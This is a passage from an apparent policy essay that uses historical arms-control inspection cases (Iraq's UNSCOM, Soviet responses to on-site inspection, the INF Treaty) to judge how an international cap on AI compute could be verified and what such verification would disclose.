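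Some of their cases also help separate the effects of technology from those of regime type. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles that would include inspections of space-launch sites, because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch facilities. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets looked quite different, so Washington stopped asking for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better satellites. Under either explanation, the obstacle disappeared while the Soviet Union was still a one-party state.

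In the case of anti-satellite weapons, a democracy objected to inspection. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, so a ban would have required close inspection. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that information disclosed by such inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to limit its military uses to fail. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they instead propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would enforce standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, that make military AI recognisable.

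Their verdict applies less clearly to a cap on compute. Inspectors who enforce a cap need to know how large a training run is, not whether its purpose is military or civilian. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) therefore places frontier compute between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is easy to see, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. An inspector measuring a training run could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are, so disclosure is the main difficulty under a high cap. If the cap is so low that a forbidden run fits into an ordinary-looking building, detection is difficult too, and AI is back in the dead zone.

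### Whether private checks remove the trade-off

Privacy-preserving verification, such as re-running sealed work in a neutral data centre, is meant to show A only whether B has complied. If it worked perfectly, Corollary 2 would apply to every regime. The 1987 INF Treaty provides a precedent. American negotiators devised a sensor for it that could identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

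Coe and Vaynman consider a different solution, a third party that sees everything but reports only whether each side is complying. Both sides have to trust it, and either may suspect it of bias or fear that the other has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Cryptography and sealed hardware could serve the same purpose with fewer people able to leak information.

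These methods protect the contents of declared computation, including the model, the training data and the code. Those are major secrets, so protecting them should raise the ceiling considerably. In the worked example, if the closed state's ceiling rose from 0.25 to 0.5, it could sign in the starting case. The range of λ in which only the open state can sign would shrink from 0.17–0.37 to 0.28–0.37, so regime type would still matter, but in fewer situations.

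Existing tools are not good enough to remove the difference fully. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without showing the data, but Baker and colleagues note that, as of early 2025, such proofs for AI still required enormous extra computing and did not hide a model's architecture. Scher and Thiergart consider secure outside testing of models nearly solved in theory for basic tests. But because current chips might not keep a major state from breaking in, they fall back on giving inspectors access to the code, which brings back the risk of exposing secrets that the technology was supposed to remove.

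Both sides also have to trust the hardware, for different reasons. A will worry that B has altered a device to send false reports, which lowers τ. B will worry about a back door through which A could copy its models or shut down its chips, which lowers the ceiling. Democracies can provoke this fear too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that people have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards.

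Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they cannot, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie also want cameras and representatives of each bloc in the factories, and thorough tests of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, testers would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one device from a sabotaged batch of 1,000. But a state with its own chip factories would have to open them to rivals, so part of the disclosure problem would move from the data centre to the factory.

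Even a trustworthy device can reveal more than it is supposed to. Daley warns that a series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if A combines them with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring. B also has to consider what A could learn from stored reports with the AI systems of a few years later. Better analysis therefore makes cheating easier to detect but also makes openness more dangerous, and Daley argues that a stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement. He wants B to be able to check what the monitors collect, keep and disclose, which he calls filterability, but he concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state.

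Hidden capacity is a larger gap, because a cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. Suppose that sealed checks catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites, while searches find only 20 per cent of secret ones. The relevant τ is then 0.2, too low for a deal in the starting case. To raise it, someone has to search places that B has not declared, and encryption cannot hide a building's contents from a person who walks through it.

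Aarne and Petrie would rely on random visits to data centres and chip factories, and on intelligence agencies. They expect the agencies to try to penetrate rivals' armed forces and intelligence services. They add that even a census of all existing chips could hardly prove that no secret government data centre exists, since a government may be able to make companies falsify their records.

Such searches would reach the places where a closed state keeps its other secrets. An unmarked building with a large power supply might contain a hidden cluster, a military command post or the records of the secret police, and an inspector may have to go in to find out which. Lowering the cap increases the number of such buildings to check.

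Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if states keep every new chip under monitoring, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. A nervous ruler might accept a few months of intrusive searches more readily than permanent ones. But he would face the largest risk during those months, before the agreement had brought him any benefit.

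## When inspection threatens the ruler: Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Saddam Hussein's Iraq is the hardest case for the premise that any government that wants an agreement will accept the monitoring it requires. By the mid-1990s Iraq had got rid of almost all its banned weapons, and it badly wanted an end to economic sanctions, which depended on proving that the weapons were gone. Yet its officials kept blocking inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, citing weapons that turned out not to exist.

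### Twelve years of inspections

Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out in early 1991. The ceasefire terms, in UN Security Council Resolution 687, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and left the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency. If Iraq complied, the Council could lift the sanctions, but it was not obliged to, and the United States had a veto.

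Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist who has studied captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists, described Iraq's first decisions about what to declare in an Oxford lecture. The senior weapons scientists advised the government to declare everything. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industry, decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. The plan soon failed because nuclear inspectors photographed a truck convoy removing equipment that had no use outside a weapons programme.

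In July 1991 Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team sent to look for Iraq's weapons, interviewed the officials involved. One adviser, Amir al-Sa'adi, thought the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq had failed to document the destruction, so it could not prove the weapons were gone.

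Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its industry in November 1993, after refusing for two years. Kamel's defection in 1995 then forced it to admit how much it had left out of its declarations. UNSCOM concluded that people at the top had organised the deception. From 1996 it concentrated on sites connected with the most senior members of the government and looked for documents instead of weapons. This brought inspectors to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Organization (SSO), the agency that protected him.

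After repeated stand-offs, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated special rules for inspecting the palaces in February 1998. Calm lasted until June, when news leaked that laboratories had found traces of the nerve agent VX on pieces of missile warheads. Iraq had declared that the warheads it destroyed in secret had never contained chemical agents. French and Swiss laboratories later got inconclusive results. In July inspectors at air force headquarters found a list of the chemical munitions Iraq had used against Iran in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it out of the chief inspector's hands. Iraq suspended cooperation in August and stopped all of UNSCOM's work in October. It agreed to cooperate again in November under threat of air strikes, but in December the inspectors reported that they could make no progress and left. Within hours the United States and Britain began four days of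 bombing.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix. Iraq kept it out until November 2002, when an American invasion had become likely. UNMOVIC then carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It found missiles that exceeded the range limit, and Iraq began to destroy them, but it found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The invasion began two days after UNMOVIC's staff withdrew.

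### The guards who had hidden the weapons

The SSO guarded Saddam and his palaces and watched the elite army units for signs of disloyalty. In the early 1990s its officers also passed on orders to the Special Republican Guard units that were hiding missiles, documents and equipment for enriching uranium. Inspectors therefore had to investigate the people who protected Saddam to find out how Iraq had hidden its weapons.

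Officers of Iraq's Special Security Organization told the Iraq Survey Group that when inspectors came, they hid material including war plans, staff lists, financial records, papers about Saddam's family, and files on prisoners and human rights violations. They took it home and brought it back afterwards. An inspector who saw a man hurrying out with a box could not tell whether it contained missile designs or a list of bodyguards.

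Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, explains in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq*, written before the war, that UNSCOM went to presidential offices because it believed decisions about weapons were made there and expected to find the paperwork. Iraqi officials replied that Saddam would hardly keep weapons in his office, and they accused the inspectors of helping the United States to overthrow him.

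The accusation was partly true. The United States was supporting Saddam's domestic opponents throughout this period. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In June 1996 Iraq refused inspectors entry to Special Republican Guard sites, and later that month it broke up a CIA-backed coup plot. In January 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that spies had used a UN team to plant listening devices in Iraq.

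Much of this evidence comes from unnamed officials and former inspectors, so the details are uncertain. But Saddam had his own evidence from his intelligence services, which bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and intercepted their calls. By early 1998 they knew that UNSCOM was also working with Israeli intelligence.

### Three explanations for the obstruction

Koblentz argues that Saddam obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s mainly to protect the organisations that protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the SSO or similar sites, which also supports Koblentz's argument. For example, an official told the Iraq Survey Group that in late 1998 Saddam refused inspectors entry to a Ba'ath Party headquarters because he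 believed they could pinpoint his location for American bombers. The official said Saddam had nothing to hide there.

Iraq's dictatorship allowed long-term monitoring of its industry but resisted inspection of its palaces much harder, so autocracy alone cannot explain the difference. Regime security explains it well, but is much less helpful for understanding the years before 1995, when Iraq really was hiding weapons programmes.

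An older explanation, known as deterrence by doubt, is that Saddam wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons. He believed chemical weapons and missiles had saved Iraq in its war with Iran. He also let his generals think he had some hidden capability, and when he told them in December 2002 that he did not, morale fell sharply. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how Washington would react if he kept inspectors out.

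That remark does not necessarily mean he was bluffing, because a ruler with no banned weapons might equally want to stop inspectors from showing Iran where his army was weak. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that also uses the captured recordings, finds no new evidence for deterrence by doubt. In the discussions it quotes, Iraqi officials worry that admitting what they had done would bring more punishment.

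Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains the obstruction partly by this fear. Each new admission proved that earlier declarations had been false and made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. She also attributes the obstruction to Saddam's trouble controlling his own officials. When he finally ordered full cooperation, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to obey and warning that the alternative was war. Some people still kept documents hidden, in a few cases in their gardens, because they hoped to profit from them or expected the regime to fall.

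Their disobedience makes more sense given how the government had treated disclosure. The brigadier who failed to hide the air force list in 1998 went to prison for it. Other officials had signed statements accepting the death penalty if they kept banned documents. A scientist with an old file at home could therefore be punished for having it or for letting foreigners find it, and had to guess which the government currently considered worse.

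The Iraq Survey Group found similar confusion among Iraq's leaders. The ministry in charge of military industry hid some of its purchases from the Iraqi agency responsible for compliance with the UN's demands. In 2001 Saddam asked the minister whether he was running any programmes that Saddam didn't know about. The minister assumed the question was a test and said no.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* objects that Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. The United States never gave Saddam a believable promise that cooperation would bring relief. As early as August 1991, he complained to advisers that he had handed over everything and received nothing in return. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The following year, Congress passed a law making Saddam's overthrow official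 US policy. Saddam told his ministers more than once that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

Different explanations fit different years. Until 1995 Iraq was mostly hiding its past weapons programmes and keeping open the option of restarting them. From 1996 to 1998 the disputes were largely about Saddam's safety, and his growing belief that cooperation would gain him nothing made them worse. By the winter of 2002 he had decided to cooperate, and the main obstacles were missing records and frightened officials. Deterrence by doubt has the weakest support, though he may well have been content to leave his generals and neighbours unsure whether he still had banned weapons.

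### How obstruction became proof of guilt

Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons. This was a fair inference in 1991, when inspectors had watched the trucks drive away. But a refusal is evidence of guilt only if a guilty government is more likely to refuse than an innocent one, and by 1998 Saddam would probably have kept foreigners away from his bodyguards whether or not he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that some intelligence analysts raised this possibility at the time. Their superiors were largely unaware of how much inspections threatened him.

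US intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman, citing the later official inquiry, say this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was known to be good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise analysts and, on their reasoning, could not count in Iraq's favour.

Cooperation didn't help Iraq much either. After Kamel defected, Iraq planted a huge collection of documents on his chicken farm so that he would take the blame, then gave them to inspectors. Years later, the CIA concluded that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, the documents mainly strengthened Iraq's reputation as a skilled deceiver.

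Duelfer shared the general suspicion and argued before the war that new inspections would fail because the weapons mattered too much to Baghdad. After the invasion he took charge of the Iraq Survey Group. Its 2004 report found no evidence that Iraq had stocks of banned weapons in 2003, although it could not rule out a few weapons of no military significance. Some of what had looked like efforts to hide banned weapons had other purposes. The army had been moving air-defence equipment to protect it from cruise missiles, and Saddam's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said it had not occurred to the committee dealing with the inspectors that this would look suspicious. Officials had also hidden papers about illegal purchases of conventional arms.

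The report also found that Iraq had built missiles that exceeded the range limit, and that several people close to Saddam had heard or inferred that he meant to restart the banned programmes once sanctions ended. American officials were therefore wrong about the weapons but had good reason to distrust his intentions.

Saddam could not convince even his own government that Iraq had no banned weapons. "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" he asked his ministers in the autumn of 2002. The minister for military industry began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something from him, because he could not believe that President George W. Bush would threaten Iraq without proof.

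Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the United States might have invaded even if inspectors had been able to prove the weapons were gone.

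### Autocracy or defeat

Personal rule made inspection more dangerous for Saddam than it would have been for most elected leaders. He used the same trusted men to hide weapons and to guard his life, because he could rely on few others. If they failed, he could expect to be killed, whereas a prime minister who loses office usually returns to private life. Fear also made his government bad at telling the truth, even after it had adopted a policy of doing so.

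Other causes of the obstruction had little to do with how Iraq was ruled. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes the arrangement as coercive disarmament rather than an arms control agreement. Braut-Hegghammer recounts that Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador to the UN who oversaw the drafting of Resolution 687, said it treated Iraq as a defeated state with no sovereign right to resist. Inspectors could go anywhere, and the United States, their most powerful backer, wanted Iraq's government gone. The closest democratic comparison is probably Germany in the 1920s, which the victors of the First World War had also disarmed by force. Its elected governments obstructed Allied inspectors too, and tolerated secret rearmament.

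Saddam's behaviour also changed, although he was still a dictator with the same bodyguards. Refusing inspections had become more dangerous than agreeing to them, and in December 2002 he told senior officers to open everything to UNMOVIC, including their battle plans if inspectors asked for them. Inspectors visited presidential sites, and at one of them he left by the back gate as they arrived.

Iraq therefore counts against the premise, but less than it first appears to. A ruler who wanted the reward turned away inspectors to protect himself, even though he had few banned weapons left to hide. But he also had good reason to doubt that he would ever get the reward, so we cannot tell from this case what he would have accepted if he had believed the promise.

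### When an AI agreement would resemble Iraq

The Iraqi case would apply to AI only if the inspected sites held the ruler's personal secrets. A data centre that only trains commercial models is more like the factories that Iraq allowed inspectors to monitor. One that also processes the secret police's surveillance, or whose guards answer to the ruler's own security service, is more like an office of Iraq's Special Security Organization (SSO). The inspecting state would also have to want the ruler overthrown, or appear to want it, and be able to pass on what its inspectors learned. The ruler would have even less reason to risk inspection if that state could withhold the promised benefits even if he complied.

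No victor could impose such terms on the United States or China today. Each could negotiate which sites inspectors may enter and what it gets in return. Each could also refuse inspections altogether, whereas Iraq risked being bombed if it refused.

Iraq's missing records could have a close parallel in AI. Suppose a government secretly trained a model that an agreement would forbid, then deleted it before joining. A trained model fits on a few portable drives, so inspectors could not confirm that no copy survived. An official might well have kept one, as some Iraqis kept centrifuge designs.

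Whether inspection threatens a ruler also depends on what the inspectors are looking for. UNSCOM wanted to enter the palaces to look for documents, which can be kept in any office. A compute cap that only very large clusters could break would give inspectors little reason to search a ruler's residence. A low cap or a ban on certain research would give them much more reason, because the evidence might be a single rack of chips or a drive in a desk.

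## Soviet answers to on-site inspection, 1946 to 1987

Unlike Saddam's Iraq, the Soviet Union could turn inspectors away without risking an invasion, and for most of four decades it did. Yet in 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories for thirteen years. The Communist Party ruled alone during both the refusals and the agreement, so one-party rule cannot by itself explain both.

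### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. Its inspectors would look for secret activity, and no government could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

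*The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), an official Soviet collection, reprints the draft treaty that Andrei Gromyko offered in reply to Baruch's plan five days later. The treaty would have banned atomic weapons and given their owners three months to destroy them, which in practice meant disarming the United States. Each state would have punished violators under its own laws, without any inspection. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called the offer disingenuous and warned Washington that it obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection". According to the N.Z. Press Association's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Potyarkin and Kortunov give two other reasons for rejecting Baruch's plan, that it would have put Soviet atomic production under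 American control and that it would have helped the United States collect military intelligence.

Moscow's formal position soon changed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's files. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitry Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested proposing permanent control by special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

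The Soviet Union followed with a detailed plan in June 1947. It would have let international inspectors enter any plant that mined, processed or stored atomic materials, check its records and weigh its stocks, and make special inspections if they suspected a violation. But the inspectors could only have recommended action to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The United States rejected the plan.

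Stalin risked little by agreeing to inspectors who would probably never arrive. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given the bomb up. The cables therefore show that a dictator could accept inspection in principle, but they are weak evidence of what he would have allowed.

### Control posts and Open Skies

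On 10 May 1955, two years after Stalin's death, the Soviet Union proposed large cuts in armed forces, with foreign observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. The observers would warn if an army massed for a surprise attack. They could not find hidden atomic bombs, and the proposal admitted that no known method could do so reliably.

Western governments complained that the observers might not be in place before disarmament began or be free to go where they wished. In a debate that December, the British minister Anthony Nutting objected that the posts would not guarantee that anyone was disarming (United Nations, 1955). The CIA judged that Moscow still opposed any effective system of control. But the United States was moving away from its own earlier proposals too. In September its negotiator placed a "reservation" on all of them, partly because Washington also doubted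 that inspectors could find hidden bombs.

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told him the same day that it was a way to spy. Prime Minister Nikolai Bulganin later argued that two such large countries could hide anything they liked from an aircraft.

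The exchange would have been unequal, because Soviet officers could already learn much about American bases from maps and newspapers. In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman discuss, CIA analysts expected the United States to gain more from general inspections for this reason, but expected the Soviet Union to gain more from inspections of atomic research.

Moscow did make some limited concessions on inspection. In November 1956 it said it would consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres either side of the line between the two blocs in Europe. In April 1957 it offered to open about 2.78 million square miles of its own territory to aerial photography in exchange for 2.73 million square miles of the United States. An American memorandum to the Soviet delegation that year, published by the US State Department, described Moscow's point that it had more land and longer frontiers to protect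 as having some validity. By then, American U-2 spy planes were photographing Soviet territory without permission.

Moscow explained its objection most clearly in a 1959 plan for general disarmament. According to Coe and Vaynman, it acknowledged in the plan that inspectors needed access to military sites, but warned that what they learned could harm a country that had not finished disarming. It therefore proposed expanding access as weapons were eliminated. The same year, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of its Antarctic stations, which held no military secrets.

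### Three inspections a year or seven

Seismographs could detect an underground nuclear explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted a test ban to let inspectors visit the site of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union replied that inspections should be voluntary because compulsory ones would uncover secrets unrelated to testing.

The two sides then bargained over an annual quota of inspections. In 1960 Moscow offered three a year and Washington asked for 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and proposed that each side rely on its own instruments. A year later, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered President John Kennedy two or three inspections to help him get a treaty through the Senate. He believed an American negotiator had said this would be enough, but the negotiator denied saying so. By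 February 1963 the United States had come down to seven.

Seven visits were a noticeably better deterrent than three to a series of secret tests, though not to a single test. If 70 tremors a year remained unexplained, one of them was a test, and inspectors chose at random, three visits would give them a 4 per cent chance of finding it and seven visits 10 per cent. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 37 per cent with three visits and 68 per cent with seven. Inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors.

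Khrushchev seems to have regarded his offer of three visits as a political gift, so a demand for more looked to him like bad faith. Kennedy could not be sure that the Senate would accept even seven. In August 1963 the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests and needed no inspectors.

American officials thought Moscow had reasons besides cheating to oppose on-site inspection. Coe and Vaynman quote a secret US paper from 1963 that gives military vulnerability as the main Soviet objection, since inspectors might find targets for a nuclear strike. The fear was reasonable because the United States had far more nuclear weapons that could reach its rival. The paper's second explanation, which has more to do with the regime, is that Soviet leaders fundamentally objected to any authority on their territory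 that they did not control and that was meant to limit what their government could do.

### Concessions before Gorbachev

In a treaty signed in May 1976, the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to let American observers watch nuclear explosions on its soil. The treaty covered peaceful explosions, which Soviet engineers used for jobs such as creating underground storage. If a group of explosions had a combined yield of more than 150 kilotons, observers from the other country could attend with their own instruments. Their job was well defined, and the host chose the site. No observers went under this rule in the Brezhnev years, and the treaty did not come into force until 1990.

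Moscow made more concessions before Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In February 1984 it said it could accept the permanent presence of inspectors at plants where states destroyed their chemical weapons. A year later it signed an agreement that let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civilian nuclear plants that Moscow had selected. These offers left Soviet officials in control of where inspectors went. Challenge inspections, which a suspicious state could demand at short notice, were much harder for Moscow to accept.

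### The Stockholm Document

The Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections in 1986 at a 35-nation conference in Stockholm on preventing surprise attacks in Europe. The agreement required states to announce large exercises at least 42 days in advance. If a state suspected that another had failed to do so, it could send up to four inspectors. The host had to reply within 24 hours of the request and admit the inspectors within 36. They then had 48 hours to inspect by land, by air or both. The host could not refuse inspections altogether, but it could keep inspectors out of restricted areas and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year.

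The rules covered the Soviet Union as far as the Urals. They applied to American forces in Europe but not to American territory. American inspectors made their first visit in August 1987, to an exercise near Minsk.

The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had argued about this in August 1986. According to Coe and Vaynman, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky pointed out that Soviet inspectors would also learn about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him, and he had to attend the talks and help carry out the policy.

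### Inspectors at the factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed on 8 December 1987, eliminated Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missile silos, but these missiles were smaller and travelled on launchers that crews could move at night.

Inspectors first checked each side's declared stocks, then watched it destroy them and confirmed that the bases had closed. They could return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. They could visit only sites on the treaty's lists, however, and both sides knew that a missile hidden elsewhere might escape them. But a total ban was easier to verify than a numerical limit would have been, because finding a single banned missile would prove a violation.

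Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors at one factory gate. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how Americans watched the trucks leaving the plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. Votkinsk no longer made the banned SS-20 but still made the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked very similar in their canisters and had almost the same first stage.

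Opening every canister would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than Moscow wanted to show, so American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, which differed in size between the two missiles. If the measurements fitted an SS-25, the missile could leave with the rest of its design still secret. The Soviet side later complained that the scanner's images covered several centimetres more than the rules allowed.

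Inspectors would find it harder to get a result as simple as the scanner's at an AI data centre, because a cap on compute would forbid only some uses of a chip, whereas an SS-20 was illegal wherever it appeared.

### The American retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". It could demand this much partly because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe at home, confident that Moscow would object and leave them with the moral high ground.

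In a 1984 dispute over a draft chemical weapons treaty, civilian officials at the Pentagon favoured unimpeded inspection of all military and government sites. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies opposed opening sensitive facilities that had nothing to do with chemical weapons, arguing that the United States should not propose rules it could not itself accept.

By 1987 Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection had become a serious possibility. In April Gorbachev suggested very intrusive checks to Secretary of State George Shultz. The Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov noted that the Americans now wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while the Soviets were offering to let them inside. Some of this may have been a bluff, but one of Gorbachev's advisers had also worked on factory inspection plans in internal papers.

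American officials now had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories. They worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods, and the CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all. Critics called the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because its terms might have let Soviet inspectors visit a breakfast cereal factory. The United States dropped the demand in August 1987.

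Verification remained the main obstacle. According to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, it topped the list of unresolved issues that advisers took to Reagan in Miami on 10 September. Less than a month before the signing, the two sides were still arguing about American sites that Washington wanted to exclude from inspection. An elected government with a free press was now raising the same objection that Moscow had raised since the 1940s. It did so once inspections became likely, which suggests that earlier American enthusiasm for openness is a poor guide to what Washington would have accepted.

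### Why Moscow changed its mind

Gorbachev's political reforms are an obvious explanation, but many came too late. The table sets the main domestic changes beside the concessions on inspection.

| Date | Inspection | Soviet politics |
|---|---|---|
| May 1976 | Observers accepted at large peaceful explosions | Brezhnev in power; dissidents in prison |
| February 1984 | Permanent inspectors accepted in principle at chemical weapons destruction plants | Chernenko takes over; no political opening |
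| March 1985 | – | Gorbachev becomes party leader |
| August–September 1986 | Challenge inspections accepted at Stockholm | Censors becoming less strict; press still controlled |
| December 1986 | – | Gorbachev frees the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile |
| June 1987 | – | Voters in a small share of districts get a choice of local candidates |
| August 1987 | First American challenge inspection | Press increasingly open; party still rules alone |
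| December 1987 | INF Treaty signed | No competitive national election yet |
| July 1988 | Americans arrive at Votkinsk | Party has just approved plans for a new parliament |
| March 1989 | – | First competitive national elections |
| March 1990 | – | Party loses its constitutional monopoly |
| June 1990 | – | New law abolishes censorship |

Electoral accountability cannot explain the INF Treaty, because Soviet voters could not remove their national leaders until well after Gorbachev signed it. Freedom of information is harder to rule out. Newspapers were becoming more open by 1987, and leaders who tolerated public criticism of the economy may have found foreign inspectors less alarming. But Moscow accepted the Stockholm inspections when the press had barely begun to open, and it made the concessions of 1976 and 1984 before then.

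Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want arms control. In 1978 the CIA estimated military spending at 11 to 13 per cent of Soviet output, and independent scholars in the late 1980s put it at 15 to 17 per cent. However, economic strain explains why he wanted a treaty better than it explains why he accepted inspectors. The country was much poorer in 1946, after the German invasion, and Stalin responded by keeping its condition secret.

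Near parity in nuclear arms probably mattered more. Around 1960 Khrushchev boasted about long-range missiles when he had only a handful, and inspectors could have exposed him. By the 1970s the Soviet arsenal roughly matched the American one, and satellites had photographed the silos. Hiding military weakness, which may also explain secrecy in other countries, was therefore a less convincing reason to keep inspectors out. But parity arrived more than a decade before the INF Treaty, so it cannot by itself explain the timing.

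Coe and Vaynman give more weight to better inspection design, since using the scanner and inspecting only one factory on each side protected other secrets. This explains American acceptance well but Soviet acceptance less well, because the Soviet Union had already agreed at Stockholm to let foreigners fly over army exercises and was offering broader factory access than the United States wanted.

The change in leadership best explains the timing. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, came to think that military secrecy protected the generals more than the country. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze describes the old opposition to inspection as largely an attempt "to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman also cite historians who think inspections gave Gorbachev a way to oversee the armed forces and arms industry. Inspectors in the Soviet Union mainly embarrassed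 officials Gorbachev wanted to control, whereas inspectors in Iraq threatened the ruler's guards.

Shevardnadze had an interest in making the old secrecy look foolish. Embarrassment and military risk also overlap, since NATO could have used what it learned about weak divisions. But the Politburo's decision in 1986 supports Shevardnadze's account, because Akhromeyev's political superiors heard his objection and rejected it.

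Concentration of power made the change easier. A few men could overrule the General Staff without persuading voters or a parliament, while Reagan needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve his treaty. The same power could also keep other places closed, and while Gorbachev was opening Votkinsk to inspectors, the Soviet Union was secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that did not provide for inspections.

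## Full nuclear inspection in South Africa, Kazakhstan and Libya

After the Cold War, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Libya went further than Gorbachev. Each renounced nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all the nuclear material on its territory. None of the three was a democracy when it agreed. South Africa became one soon afterwards, but Kazakhstan kept the same president until 2019, and Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya for almost eight more years. A government can therefore accept full nuclear inspection without a change of regime, although some of Libya's secrets came out only after Gaddafi fell.

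### South Africa disarmed before it disclosed

Under apartheid the black majority of South Africans had no vote in national elections. In 1971 the government approved secret research on nuclear explosives for mining, and in 1974 the prime minister redirected the work towards a small deterrent. By late 1989 the programme had produced six nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh. They used the same simple method as the Hiroshima bomb, firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another.

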